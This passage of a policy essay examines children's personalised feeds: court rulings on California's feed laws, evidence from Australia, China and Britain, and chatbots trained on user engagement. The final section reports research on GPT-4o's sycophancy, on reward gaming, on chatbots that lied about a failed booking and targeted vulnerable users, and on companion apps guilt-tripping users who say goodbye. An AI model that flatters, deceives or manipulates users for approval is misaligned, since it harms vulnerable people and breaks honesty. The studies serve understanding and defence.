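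Davila decided only who is speaking through the feeds, not whether children's clicks are good evidence of what they want or what is good for the child. He wrote that the feeds "merely reflect to users their revealed preferences", and his argument would be the same if they reflected those preferences perfectly. The ruling lets a legislature discount engagement signals without having to defend the feed rules under the First Amendment, but it provides no evidence that the legislature should discount them.

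His reasoning about expression does not depend on the user's age either. If a feed is not the platform's speech when a minor uses it, it is hard to see why it would be when an adult does. Chatbots raise a further question because they compose text as well as rank it.

### Is a feed really a mirror?

YouTube replies that its recommendations reflect "its own editorial judgments" about which videos each user will find relevant, valuable and enjoyable, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations*. A YouTube engineering executive told the court that the system aims for long-term user satisfaction.

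This argument has some merit. In the earlier example of two videos, the volcano film moved ahead once the child's predicted answer got enough weight, although the child's behaviour had not changed. An engineer chooses that weight, so the feed reflects the company's decision as well as the child's interests, and "mirror" is too simple a description.

That decision may not be expressive, because the engineer has chosen what kind of evidence to trust without saying anything about volcanoes. The same weight would move a chemistry lecture or a prank up the ranking if children tended to approve of it. On Davila's view, this is still a method for filling in the blank. The objection would be stronger if the evidence showed that a company tuned the weights to show users more of a certain kind of material, such as educational videos. Nelson allows for this in the opinion, writing that an algorithm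 is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions.

A magazine editor who prints whatever will sell is also following readers' tastes, and the magazine is clearly speech. Davila's distinction must be that the editor reads the articles, while the ranking system works without understanding the content. That is partly a factual claim about software, and it may become harder to defend as recommender systems do more analysis of the images and speech in videos.

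Davila separates decisions based on a platform's own standards from decisions based on users' data, and either kind can raise or lower a post. A platform that promoted science videos because it valued science, for example, would presumably be expressing itself. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects a platform when it removes a post but not when it recommends one. That would be a strange distinction, but it is not the one Davila draws.

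Google also objects to California's motive. In a court filing described in MLex's *Google files reply in support of pausing California social-media addiction law* (2026), it argued that the state may not force a company to change its expression because the state finds it "too compelling". The Ninth Circuit remarked that California thinks personalised feeds "work too well". This is a fair criticism of the policy, because SB 976 restricts feeds that hold a child through lasting interest in the same way as feeds that make it hard to stop. But the constitutional argument still depends on the feed being expression, which is in dispute.

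If the companies win that point on appeal, California could still win the case. The Ninth Circuit has held that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral, so the feed rules might need to pass only intermediate scrutiny, as the private-account default did. The state would then have to justify the rules with evidence about harm and about how much speech they restrict, which Davila's approach does not require.

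### What do teenagers lose?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more concerned with users' rights than with platforms'. Writing for the EFF, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users. The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it, and the videos in a feed are speech even if the ranking is not.

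Davila rejected a version of this argument from the companies. SB 976 does not remove any video, and minors can still search for what they want. He contrasted it with the federal law in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), which had led most cable operators to stop showing certain channels to anyone for two thirds of the day. The Ninth Circuit likewise noted that minors could search for content or follow its creators.

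This answers the claim that the law censors particular videos, but it is less convincing about whether minors will still discover things they would not search for. A fifteen-year-old who has never heard of competitive bridge building will not search for it, and a teenager who is unsure about their sexuality may not know what to type or want to type it. The legislature seems to have recognised the problem, since AB 1709 creates an advisory commission whose subjects include safe access to online community for isolated LGBTQ+ youth. Non-personalised feeds can also introduce people to new things, but they are likely to favour whatever is popular.

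Davila also responded to the point about receiving speech partly by returning to whether the platforms' curation is expressive. That does not fully answer the EFF's objection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), on which the companies relied, the Supreme Court protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home even though the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the recipient's right did not depend on the speech being protected. But Georgia had made it a crime to possess the films, whereas a teenager in California can still watch any video on the site. The burden on teenagers is real but much smaller, and a court could well accept it if California shows that the feeds do harm.

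The EFF regards AB 1709 as worse. In July, its *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026) called the amended bill "a ban on social media access" for under-16s and a threat to everyone's privacy. The final text permits accounts without addictive features, so the law is not a ban in form. But a platform that considers such accounts too expensive to build must delete its under-16 accounts, which would have the same effect for those users. Adults are also worse off under this approach, because a platform has to check a user's age before providing a personalised feed.

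### The appeals and the November 2026 lawsuits

The companies appealed the August ruling and asked Davila to block the feed rules in the meantime. Meta said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused again later that month because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. California may therefore enforce the feed rules while the Ninth Circuit considers the appeals. In early 2025, however, Davila had partly granted NetChoice an injunction during its own appeal. His *Order Granting in Part Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that a judge may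 do this on a new and difficult legal question even if the judge believes the original decision was correct.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, suggests that the ruling gives other states a template. The template is fairly weak for now, because a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal courts in nine western states, but not in New York.

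Google, Meta and TikTok filed three further suits on 4 November 2026, this time to block AB 1709 before it takes effect in January. According to the Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google emphasises parental choice, Meta emphasises editorial discretion, and TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. Meta accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

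EPIC, which supported California in the earlier cases, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* (EPIC, 2026) that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila has already rejected. That is right about Meta's claim to editorial discretion. Google's argument about parents is stronger than it was against SB 976, because families could opt out of every restriction the Ninth Circuit considered in 2025, and they cannot opt out of AB 1709. But if a feed is not speech and minors can still find the videos, the First Amendment may not require the state to offer parents a choice.

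The companies also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. They therefore want the feed to count as their own expression under the First Amendment and as other people's content under Section 230. These claims are in tension but not strictly contradictory, because a bookshop can express itself through its selection without having written the books. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. If recommendations only mirror the user, as Davila held, that reasoning would not apply, and the companies might gain a Section 230 defence from the ruling they are appealing.

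## Have these rules changed what children do or how they fare?

If the Ninth Circuit decides that personalised feeds are speech, California will probably need evidence that restricting them helps children. The evidence would have to show that companies changed their designs, that children then used the services differently, and that they were better off as a result. Each of these can happen without the next. Children might press "play" just as often after an app switches off autoplay, or they might watch fewer videos but spend the time on a game that is equally hard to stop playing.

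### Did companies change their designs?

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) gives the fullest count of the changes companies have made to children's privacy and safety. It was written for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics runs with 5Rights. Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announcements and found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024. The most in any year was 42, in 2021, when companies had to start conforming to the UK children's code.

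Almost half of the changes, 63, were to defaults. Only 12 of those came before 2021. Another 25 came in 2021, including 21 in the summer or early autumn, around the code's September deadline. That July, for example, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default. The companies also changed defaults for autoplay, messaging and video sharing. All four companies restricted profiling-based advertising to children, partly in 2021 and fully by 2023, as the DSA's ban approached.

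The timing suggests that the rules had an effect, but there is little other evidence of this. Only five announcements mentioned a law. Four cited the DSA, one cited an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none cited the children's code. The lack of citations is weak evidence against an effect, because companies prefer to present safety features as their own idea. But public criticism can also lead companies to change a design without any new law. In 2024, Snap turned off by default a feature that showed paying users how they ranked among a friend's friends, after complaints that it made children anxious. Comparing the same app in countries with and without the code would help separate these causes, and Wood recommends that companies state where each change applies.

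Counting changes also gives a minor new setting the same weight as a redesigned feed. Meta announced 61 changes and Snap 11, which could mean that Meta did more, had more to fix or publicised its work better. Wood asked 50 companies for more information, and only eight replied. She is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the code, and 5Rights campaigns for rules of this kind. The announcements are public, so others can check the count, but a less sympathetic researcher might have attributed fewer of the changes to regulation.

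Most of the changes had little to do with engagement. Wood classed 56 of them, the largest group, as addressing harmful content. YouTube, for example, set limits for teenagers on repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights, which a company can do while still ranking every other video by watch time.

A follow-up study of 70 platforms, including games and chatbots, found 108 changes between 2024 and 2026. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four largest companies had moved from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. These tools work only if someone turns them on, and there is little independently audited evidence of how many families use them or how well they work. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026) reports that only five platforms answered the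 researchers' requests for information.

Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the four companies turned to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify because they had already changed their main defaults. Ofcom looked at services directly and found "minimal differences between child and adult accounts". That should lower confidence in the announcements, although the accounts could also be similar because a company gives adults the same protections as children, which the code allows.

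### Fewer children's videos on YouTube

YouTube's 2019 settlement under COPPA led to a larger and better measured change. From January 2020, YouTube limited personalisation on videos made for children. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 leading American channels and compared how much those that made children's videos changed after the settlement with how much the others changed. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but not of events that may have affected children's channels more, such as school closures during the pandemic.

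The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that creators of children's videos produced 18% less content and moved towards videos for other audiences. The share of their content that was original fell by 9%, manual captions fell by 28%, and viewers' ratings fell by 9%. Views of children's channels fell by 20%, and the largest children's channels gained a bigger share of both production and viewing.

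The 20% fall in views might not be a loss to children. YouTube had removed features such as notifications to subscribers, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such features produce some views that users would rather have skipped. The drop in quality is harder to defend. Deaf children clearly lose from having fewer captions, and children who move to general-audience videos may end up with more personalisation than before.

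The study cannot show which restriction caused the damage, because YouTube stopped personalised advertising and removed engagement features at the same time. If creators cut production because each view earned less, a rule that changed only how videos are ranked might have a much smaller effect on supply. The 2024 draft also listed personalised search and recommendations as removed, but the published abstract does not. The results are good evidence that privacy rules can reduce the supply of children's content, but weak evidence about the effect of ending recommendations based on a child's behaviour.

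### China's limits on gaming time

China directly limited how long minors could play online games. Its 2019 rules allowed them 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10pm and 8am. In September 2021, the government began allowing play only from 8pm to 9pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, according to PC Gamer's *China's gaming restrictions are an 'ineffective policy' that hasn't cut playtime*.

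Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested China's 2019 playtime limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). They used anonymised records from Unity, an American company whose software runs many games, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion Chinese profiles. According to PocketGamer.biz, the main analysis covered August 2019 to January 2020 and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week.

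Heavy play did not fall after the rules began. In any given week, heavy play on an account was 1.14 times more likely than before (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). With so much data, even a trivial change would be statistically clear, so Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to ignore any effect smaller than a doubling, and they did not treat this increase as meaningful. An analysis of the stricter 2021 limits gave a similar result.

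*No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Mobile Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates* (Zendle and Drachen, 2023) is a serious problem for anyone who expected a national cap to reduce heavy gaming, but it is weaker evidence about whether minors obeyed. The profiles covered players of all ages and outnumbered China's population, so many people must have had more than one. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and every one of them stopped, heavy play would fall by only a tenth, far less than the study was designed to detect. The measure would also miss a boy who cut his gaming from three hours a day to 90 minutes, as the government wanted, because he never played heavily by the study's definition. The finding also covers only mobile games, which are one segment of the industry.

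### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers the law to cover ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties. The law restricts accounts, not viewing, so a thirteen-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

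eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the regulator's first evaluation. It follows 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, from just before the rule began to March and April 2026.

| Survey result | Before the rule | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
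| Children who used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Of every 100 children surveyed, 13 had an account before the rule but not afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account, and three had stopped. Children reported using social media as often as before, and about three in five still used it every day.

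The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the rule's effects from other changes. The first round ran into the summer holidays, while the second took place during term. eSafety thinks this may explain why children reported more homework, and it could also explain some of the extra messaging. The children were also a few months older by the second round, and more of them would normally have opened accounts by then, so the rule may have had a slightly larger effect than the table shows.

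An earlier eSafety announcement was more encouraging. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) says that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3% and that more than five million accounts were restricted. The percentages probably come from the regulator's survey of parents, while the later evaluation asked the children. If parents are becoming less aware of what their children use, a survey of parents will exaggerate the fall. The number of restricted accounts is also a poor guide to use, since a child can lose one account and keep another.

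*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) surveyed 436 adolescents before the rule and 408 of them again about three months later. It used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be much alike except that the rule covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would be evidence that the rule had worked.

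Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump in the probability of daily use at the age threshold, but their study could not have detected a moderate one. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points, which covers almost every possible result. Only 49 teenagers below the threshold and 38 above it were close enough to it in age to be included. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 points, which would be a very large effect for any policy in its first three months.

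The simpler figures are somewhat more favourable to the rule. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 or 15 at follow-up, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. An effective rule could produce that pattern, but the groups were small. Some of the older teenagers had also turned 16 only after the rule began, so their use may have risen because they returned to their accounts. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed.

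Comparing teenagers just under and just over sixteen could also understate the rule's effect, because many of them share friends. If fifteen-year-olds leave an app, their sixteen-year-old friends may use it less too, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. This is especially relevant in Australia, where one hope was that children would stop using social media once their friends did.

### False ages and borrowed accounts

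Most Australian children who kept an account did not have to try very hard. In eSafety's survey, which let them give more than one reason, half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account listed their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Fewer had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's ID (12%), had help from a parent (10.9%) or used a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location (7.4%).

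Barnes and colleagues also found that only 2–3% of under-16s used a VPN, while 15–19% used a fake account and 9–29% used someone else's, depending on the age group and platform. In China, too, minors could avoid the gaming limits by borrowing a relative's account.

A false age undermines other protections, including any rule that discounts minors' engagement signals, because the operator treats the child as an adult. If the child borrows a parent's account, the system combines both people's clicks and may learn something misleading about each.

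Evidence from Britain is mixed on whether better age checks help. Posos Devrani cites research the charity Internet Matters did after new duties under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Almost half of the children thought age checks were easy to get around, about a third had done so, and more than a quarter of parents had let their child do it. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30–50% in access to pornographic websites after age checks were introduced. But VPN subscriptions also surged, and some of that fall may not be real because VPN users can appear to be in another country. The UK government has promised measures to reduce circumvention of online safety protections.

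### Were children in Australia better off?

In eSafety's survey, children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing stayed about the same. Very few of the children had left social media, so this result is not evidence that leaving has no benefit. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy has achieved its intended outcomes, because platforms have not yet removed enough accounts.

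Of the children surveyed, 65.4% said the rule had had no impact on them, 19.9% reported a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one. Beforehand, 43.8% had expected a negative impact and 19.3% a positive one. Some missed group chats about sports or school assignments, or felt cut off from friends. Others said they spent more time with their families or felt less pressure to be online. In the BMJ study, more participants reported an increase in time spent outdoors than a decrease, although these were their own impressions.

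Attitudes seem to have changed faster than behaviour. The share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. These shifts may owe as much to publicity as to the rule, but they affect how children's choices should be interpreted. A child who joins an app because the whole class is on it has shown a wish not to be left out. That child might be happier if nobody in the class used the app, but a record of the child's clicks would not reveal this.

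### Experiments on what users want

The most direct evidence on whether engagement reflects what people want comes from experiments with adults. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks, and gave some an app for setting their own daily limits.

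Participants who had been paid to use social media less continued to do so after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Those who could set limits on their own use cut it by about 16% without being paid. People satisfied with their use would have no reason to set a limit that stopped them, so this suggests a problem of self-control. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

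That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, but the limits are strong evidence by themselves, because participants chose them and then lived with them. They resemble the gap between planned and actual viewing that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed to measure. On this estimate, about two thirds of use has some other explanation, so an operator that ignored engagement would discard a lot of accurate information.

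Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested ranking more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected posts from the Twitter feeds of about 800 users, some from the platform's engagement-based ranking and others from a feed in date order. Users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

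The engagement-based feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Milli and colleagues then built a feed ranked by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility, but it might also show people fewer posts from the other political side.

This is close to a test of the European Commission's approach of putting explicit signals first, but users answered questions about every post in the sample, which no child would do in everyday use. Nobody used the new feed for a month either, so the study can't show whether they would have used it less, slept better or gone back to the old one.

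Both samples were adults, and the results may not apply to minors. Children may have more trouble stopping, which would make the 31% figure too low for them. But parents and schools already limit many children's use, and a teenager might resent a limit that an adult would choose. For *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms*, Ofcom spoke to children who said they spent longer online than they had planned or realised. The report linked this extra time to features that trigger impulses, offer rewards, make users lose track of time or apply social pressure. Because Ofcom chose children who already reported the problem, its findings help explain how the problem arises but not how common it is, and they can't establish that removing the features would solve it.

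### How much harm does social media do to adolescents?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness since the early 2010s. He recommends no smartphones before high school and no social media before 16. Some research fits this view. Barnes and colleagues cite studies that associate heavy or unregulated use with anxiety, depression and poorer sleep, and others that associate social media with substance use. Haidt also argues that much of the harm affects whole groups. A girl who leaves social media alone still has friends who spend their evenings on it, so comparing her with them may understate the effect of everyone leaving. Averages can also hide severe cases. A DSIT report lists exploitation, distress from bullying and premature death among the harms to individual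 children.

Critics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski reply that Haidt has mistaken correlation for cause. Unhappiness may lead to more time online, or a third factor, such as trouble at home, may cause both. According to Wood, Odgers reviewed 40 earlier studies in 2020 and found no causal link between adolescents' mental health and smartphones or social media. A 2023 analysis of 72 countries found no evidence that the spread of Facebook had led to mental illness. Barnes and colleagues say the reported associations are often weak and depend on the child, the content and how the child uses it. Social media also helps some teenagers find friends and information, and a ban takes that help away from those who were never at risk.

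The critics are right that the evidence does not support blaming social media for most adolescent mental illness. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* reports a lack of high-quality causal evidence. But the average effect can be small even if some children are seriously harmed. Suppose one child in 100 loses 10 points on a wellbeing scale and each of the other 99 gains 0.1. The average falls by just 0.001 points, and a study of averages would find nothing. The report recommends distinguishing harms to individuals from effects on the whole population.

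### What can precaution justify?

Children lose little from the ICO's precautionary approach to autoplay, even if the harm from autoplay turns out to be small. A fourteen-year-old whose account is closed may lose a group chat, a source of news and contact with relatives abroad. Without better evidence, precaution is a good argument for turning autoplay off by default but a much weaker one for closing accounts.

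These rules can also cause unexpected harms. Regulators who wanted to protect children's data on YouTube may not have expected fewer captions, and Australia's legislators presumably didn't want parents to know less about their children's social media use. Governments that adopt precautionary rules therefore need some way to discover the effects. Australia has made a better start on this than most. eSafety plans further surveys up to 24 months after the rule began, an independent review must follow, and Barnes and colleagues planned a second round for December 2026.

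There is also a dispute over who has to provide the evidence. Barnes and colleagues cite a report from the office of the US Surgeon General, which found too little evidence to determine whether social media is sufficiently safe for children. That would be a reason to keep a new medicine off the market, but when the government restricts speech, American courts generally put the burden of proof on the government. The follow-up to Wood's study favours the approach used for medicines and recommends that companies test high-risk services for child safety before launch.

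A rule about ranking can rest on a narrower claim than a ban can. To justify giving a child's stated wishes more weight than watch time, a regulator needs to show only that watch time is an unreliable guide to what the child wants and that the child's answers can correct it. The regulator does not need to prove that social media causes depression. The experiments support the narrower claim fairly well for adults. A platform could test it with teenagers by giving two groups differently ranked feeds and asking both, a month later, which evenings they regretted spending on the platform.

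## What happens when chatbots are trained on engagement?

A chatbot composes its own replies, whereas a feed only selects videos that other people have made, so training a chatbot on users' reactions changes the content itself. Those reactions can be engagement signals, such as whether the user kept talking, or explicit signals, such as a thumbs-up, and both kinds have misled developers.

### How does a chatbot learn from its users?

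A chatbot runs on a language model, which can produce many replies to the same message. To favour the better ones, developers usually build a reward model, a second program that scores a possible reply based on the conversation so far. They train it on replies that people have judged, either deliberately or through their behaviour.

Often the examples are comparisons in which someone picked the better of two replies. The standard formula is then:

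probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one reply scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

The developer can use the scores as a filter, so that the chatbot drafts several replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This method can only pick from what the chatbot would have written anyway. Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Over many rounds, this can lead to replies that the original chatbot would almost never have written.

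### Chai's experiment in 2023

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used a reward model to keep people talking. The chatbot was primitive by today's standards, but the paper is unusually open about what the company measured.

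The team tried three signals:

- **Continuation.** A reply counted as a success if the user went on to send a set number of further messages. If that number was two, the last two replies in every conversation were failures and all the earlier ones were successes.
- **Retries.** A reply failed if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- **Star ratings.** The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

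The reward model learned to predict success from millions of these examples. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the best score.

The team measured conversation length by randomly giving users the chatbot with or without the reward model and comparing the two groups, usually over twelve hours. To measure retention, the share of users still active a given number of days after their first chat, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes in one thirty-day test, relative to the chatbot without the reward model.

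| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other tests lengthened conversations even more, by up to 70%. But the signal that lengthened conversations most did least to bring users back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this could happen if users would rather not have sent some of the extra messages. Retries, a mild form of complaint, were a better guide to retention than continued chatting. Nobody asked the users whether they were glad they had stayed, so even the retention figures could partly reflect habit.

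Training on star ratings lengthened conversations less than training on whether users continued the conversation. Training on four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while training the model to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the top rating carried little information. The paper is a company's own draft with a few results still marked "X", so the exact figures deserve some caution.

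### Engagement training at Meta

More recent work from Meta shows that the practice is not limited to small start-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the chatbot, and depth is how much they use it when they do.

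Meta tested each new version for a week on randomly chosen users. Of the eight versions it released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some changes were probably good for users. For example, the chatbot became much less likely to refuse harmless requests and better at staying in character.

The main training signal came from paid annotators, who compared replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. A regulator who asked only whether a company relied on explicit ratings or on behaviour would miss that these deliberate human judgements were about engagement.

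Nie and colleagues also built models that predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided not to use them directly in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the reward model gave higher scores to flattery. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers above useful questions. Meta kept both signals in a smaller role, to help select training examples.

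The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot failed. A reward model fitted to user conversations scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had become good at getting high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing users. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign. This helps the company catch a chatbot that scores well but bores people. It would not flag a chatbot for keeping people up later than they wanted.

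### The thumbs-up and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it became markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation of the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy but have not been shown to be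 the only cause.

A simplified example shows how the weights matter. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks whether to send a furious message to a friend. A candid reply advises waiting until tomorrow. It gets 0.8 for quality and has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply tells the teenager to send the message, and gets 0.5 for quality with a 90% chance of a thumbs-up. If w is the weight on the thumbs-up, then:

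reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| Weight on the thumbs-up (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The two replies switch order at w = 0.375. Giving more weight to the user's rating moves the worse reply up, whereas in the app that ranked two videos by watch time and a child's answers, giving more weight to the answers moved the better video up.

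OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem because they relied partly on the same evidence. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. It has since added such tests and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics are good.

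OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that better feedback might solve it. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026 and quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), concludes that sycophancy is "preferred by users and drives engagement".

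### Can training single out vulnerable users?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on user ratings can produce a chatbot that behaves well with most people and badly with a few. This is harder to notice than flattery that everyone receives.

Researchers started with a small model that already had safety training, and used other models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the replies that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal if they had said they wanted to and would approve of the encouragement. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the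 chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Next, the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even in a version where the details did not describe the users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, because they measure a model's general behaviour.

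The obvious remedies worked only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

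Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect a chatbot in training, not how often real people give them. But 2% is a low threshold, and a chatbot can often infer from a mention of homework or a strict parent that it is talking to a teenager. If teenagers reward flattery more readily than adults do, the same process could produce a chatbot that mainly flatters teenagers, though this has not been tested.

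### What happens when a user says goodbye?

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which they have no reason to do with a video feed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers then classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

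| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. The result for Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can simply say goodbye.

The audit cannot show whether engagement training caused the other results. Chai, which had published its method for making conversations longer, had the lowest rate of the five. Some characters may cling to the user because their creators wrote them that way, or because the model learned from fiction in which people plead with each other to stay.

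There is clearer evidence that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep users talking. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, each person talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even a reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm kept people for 63 seconds.

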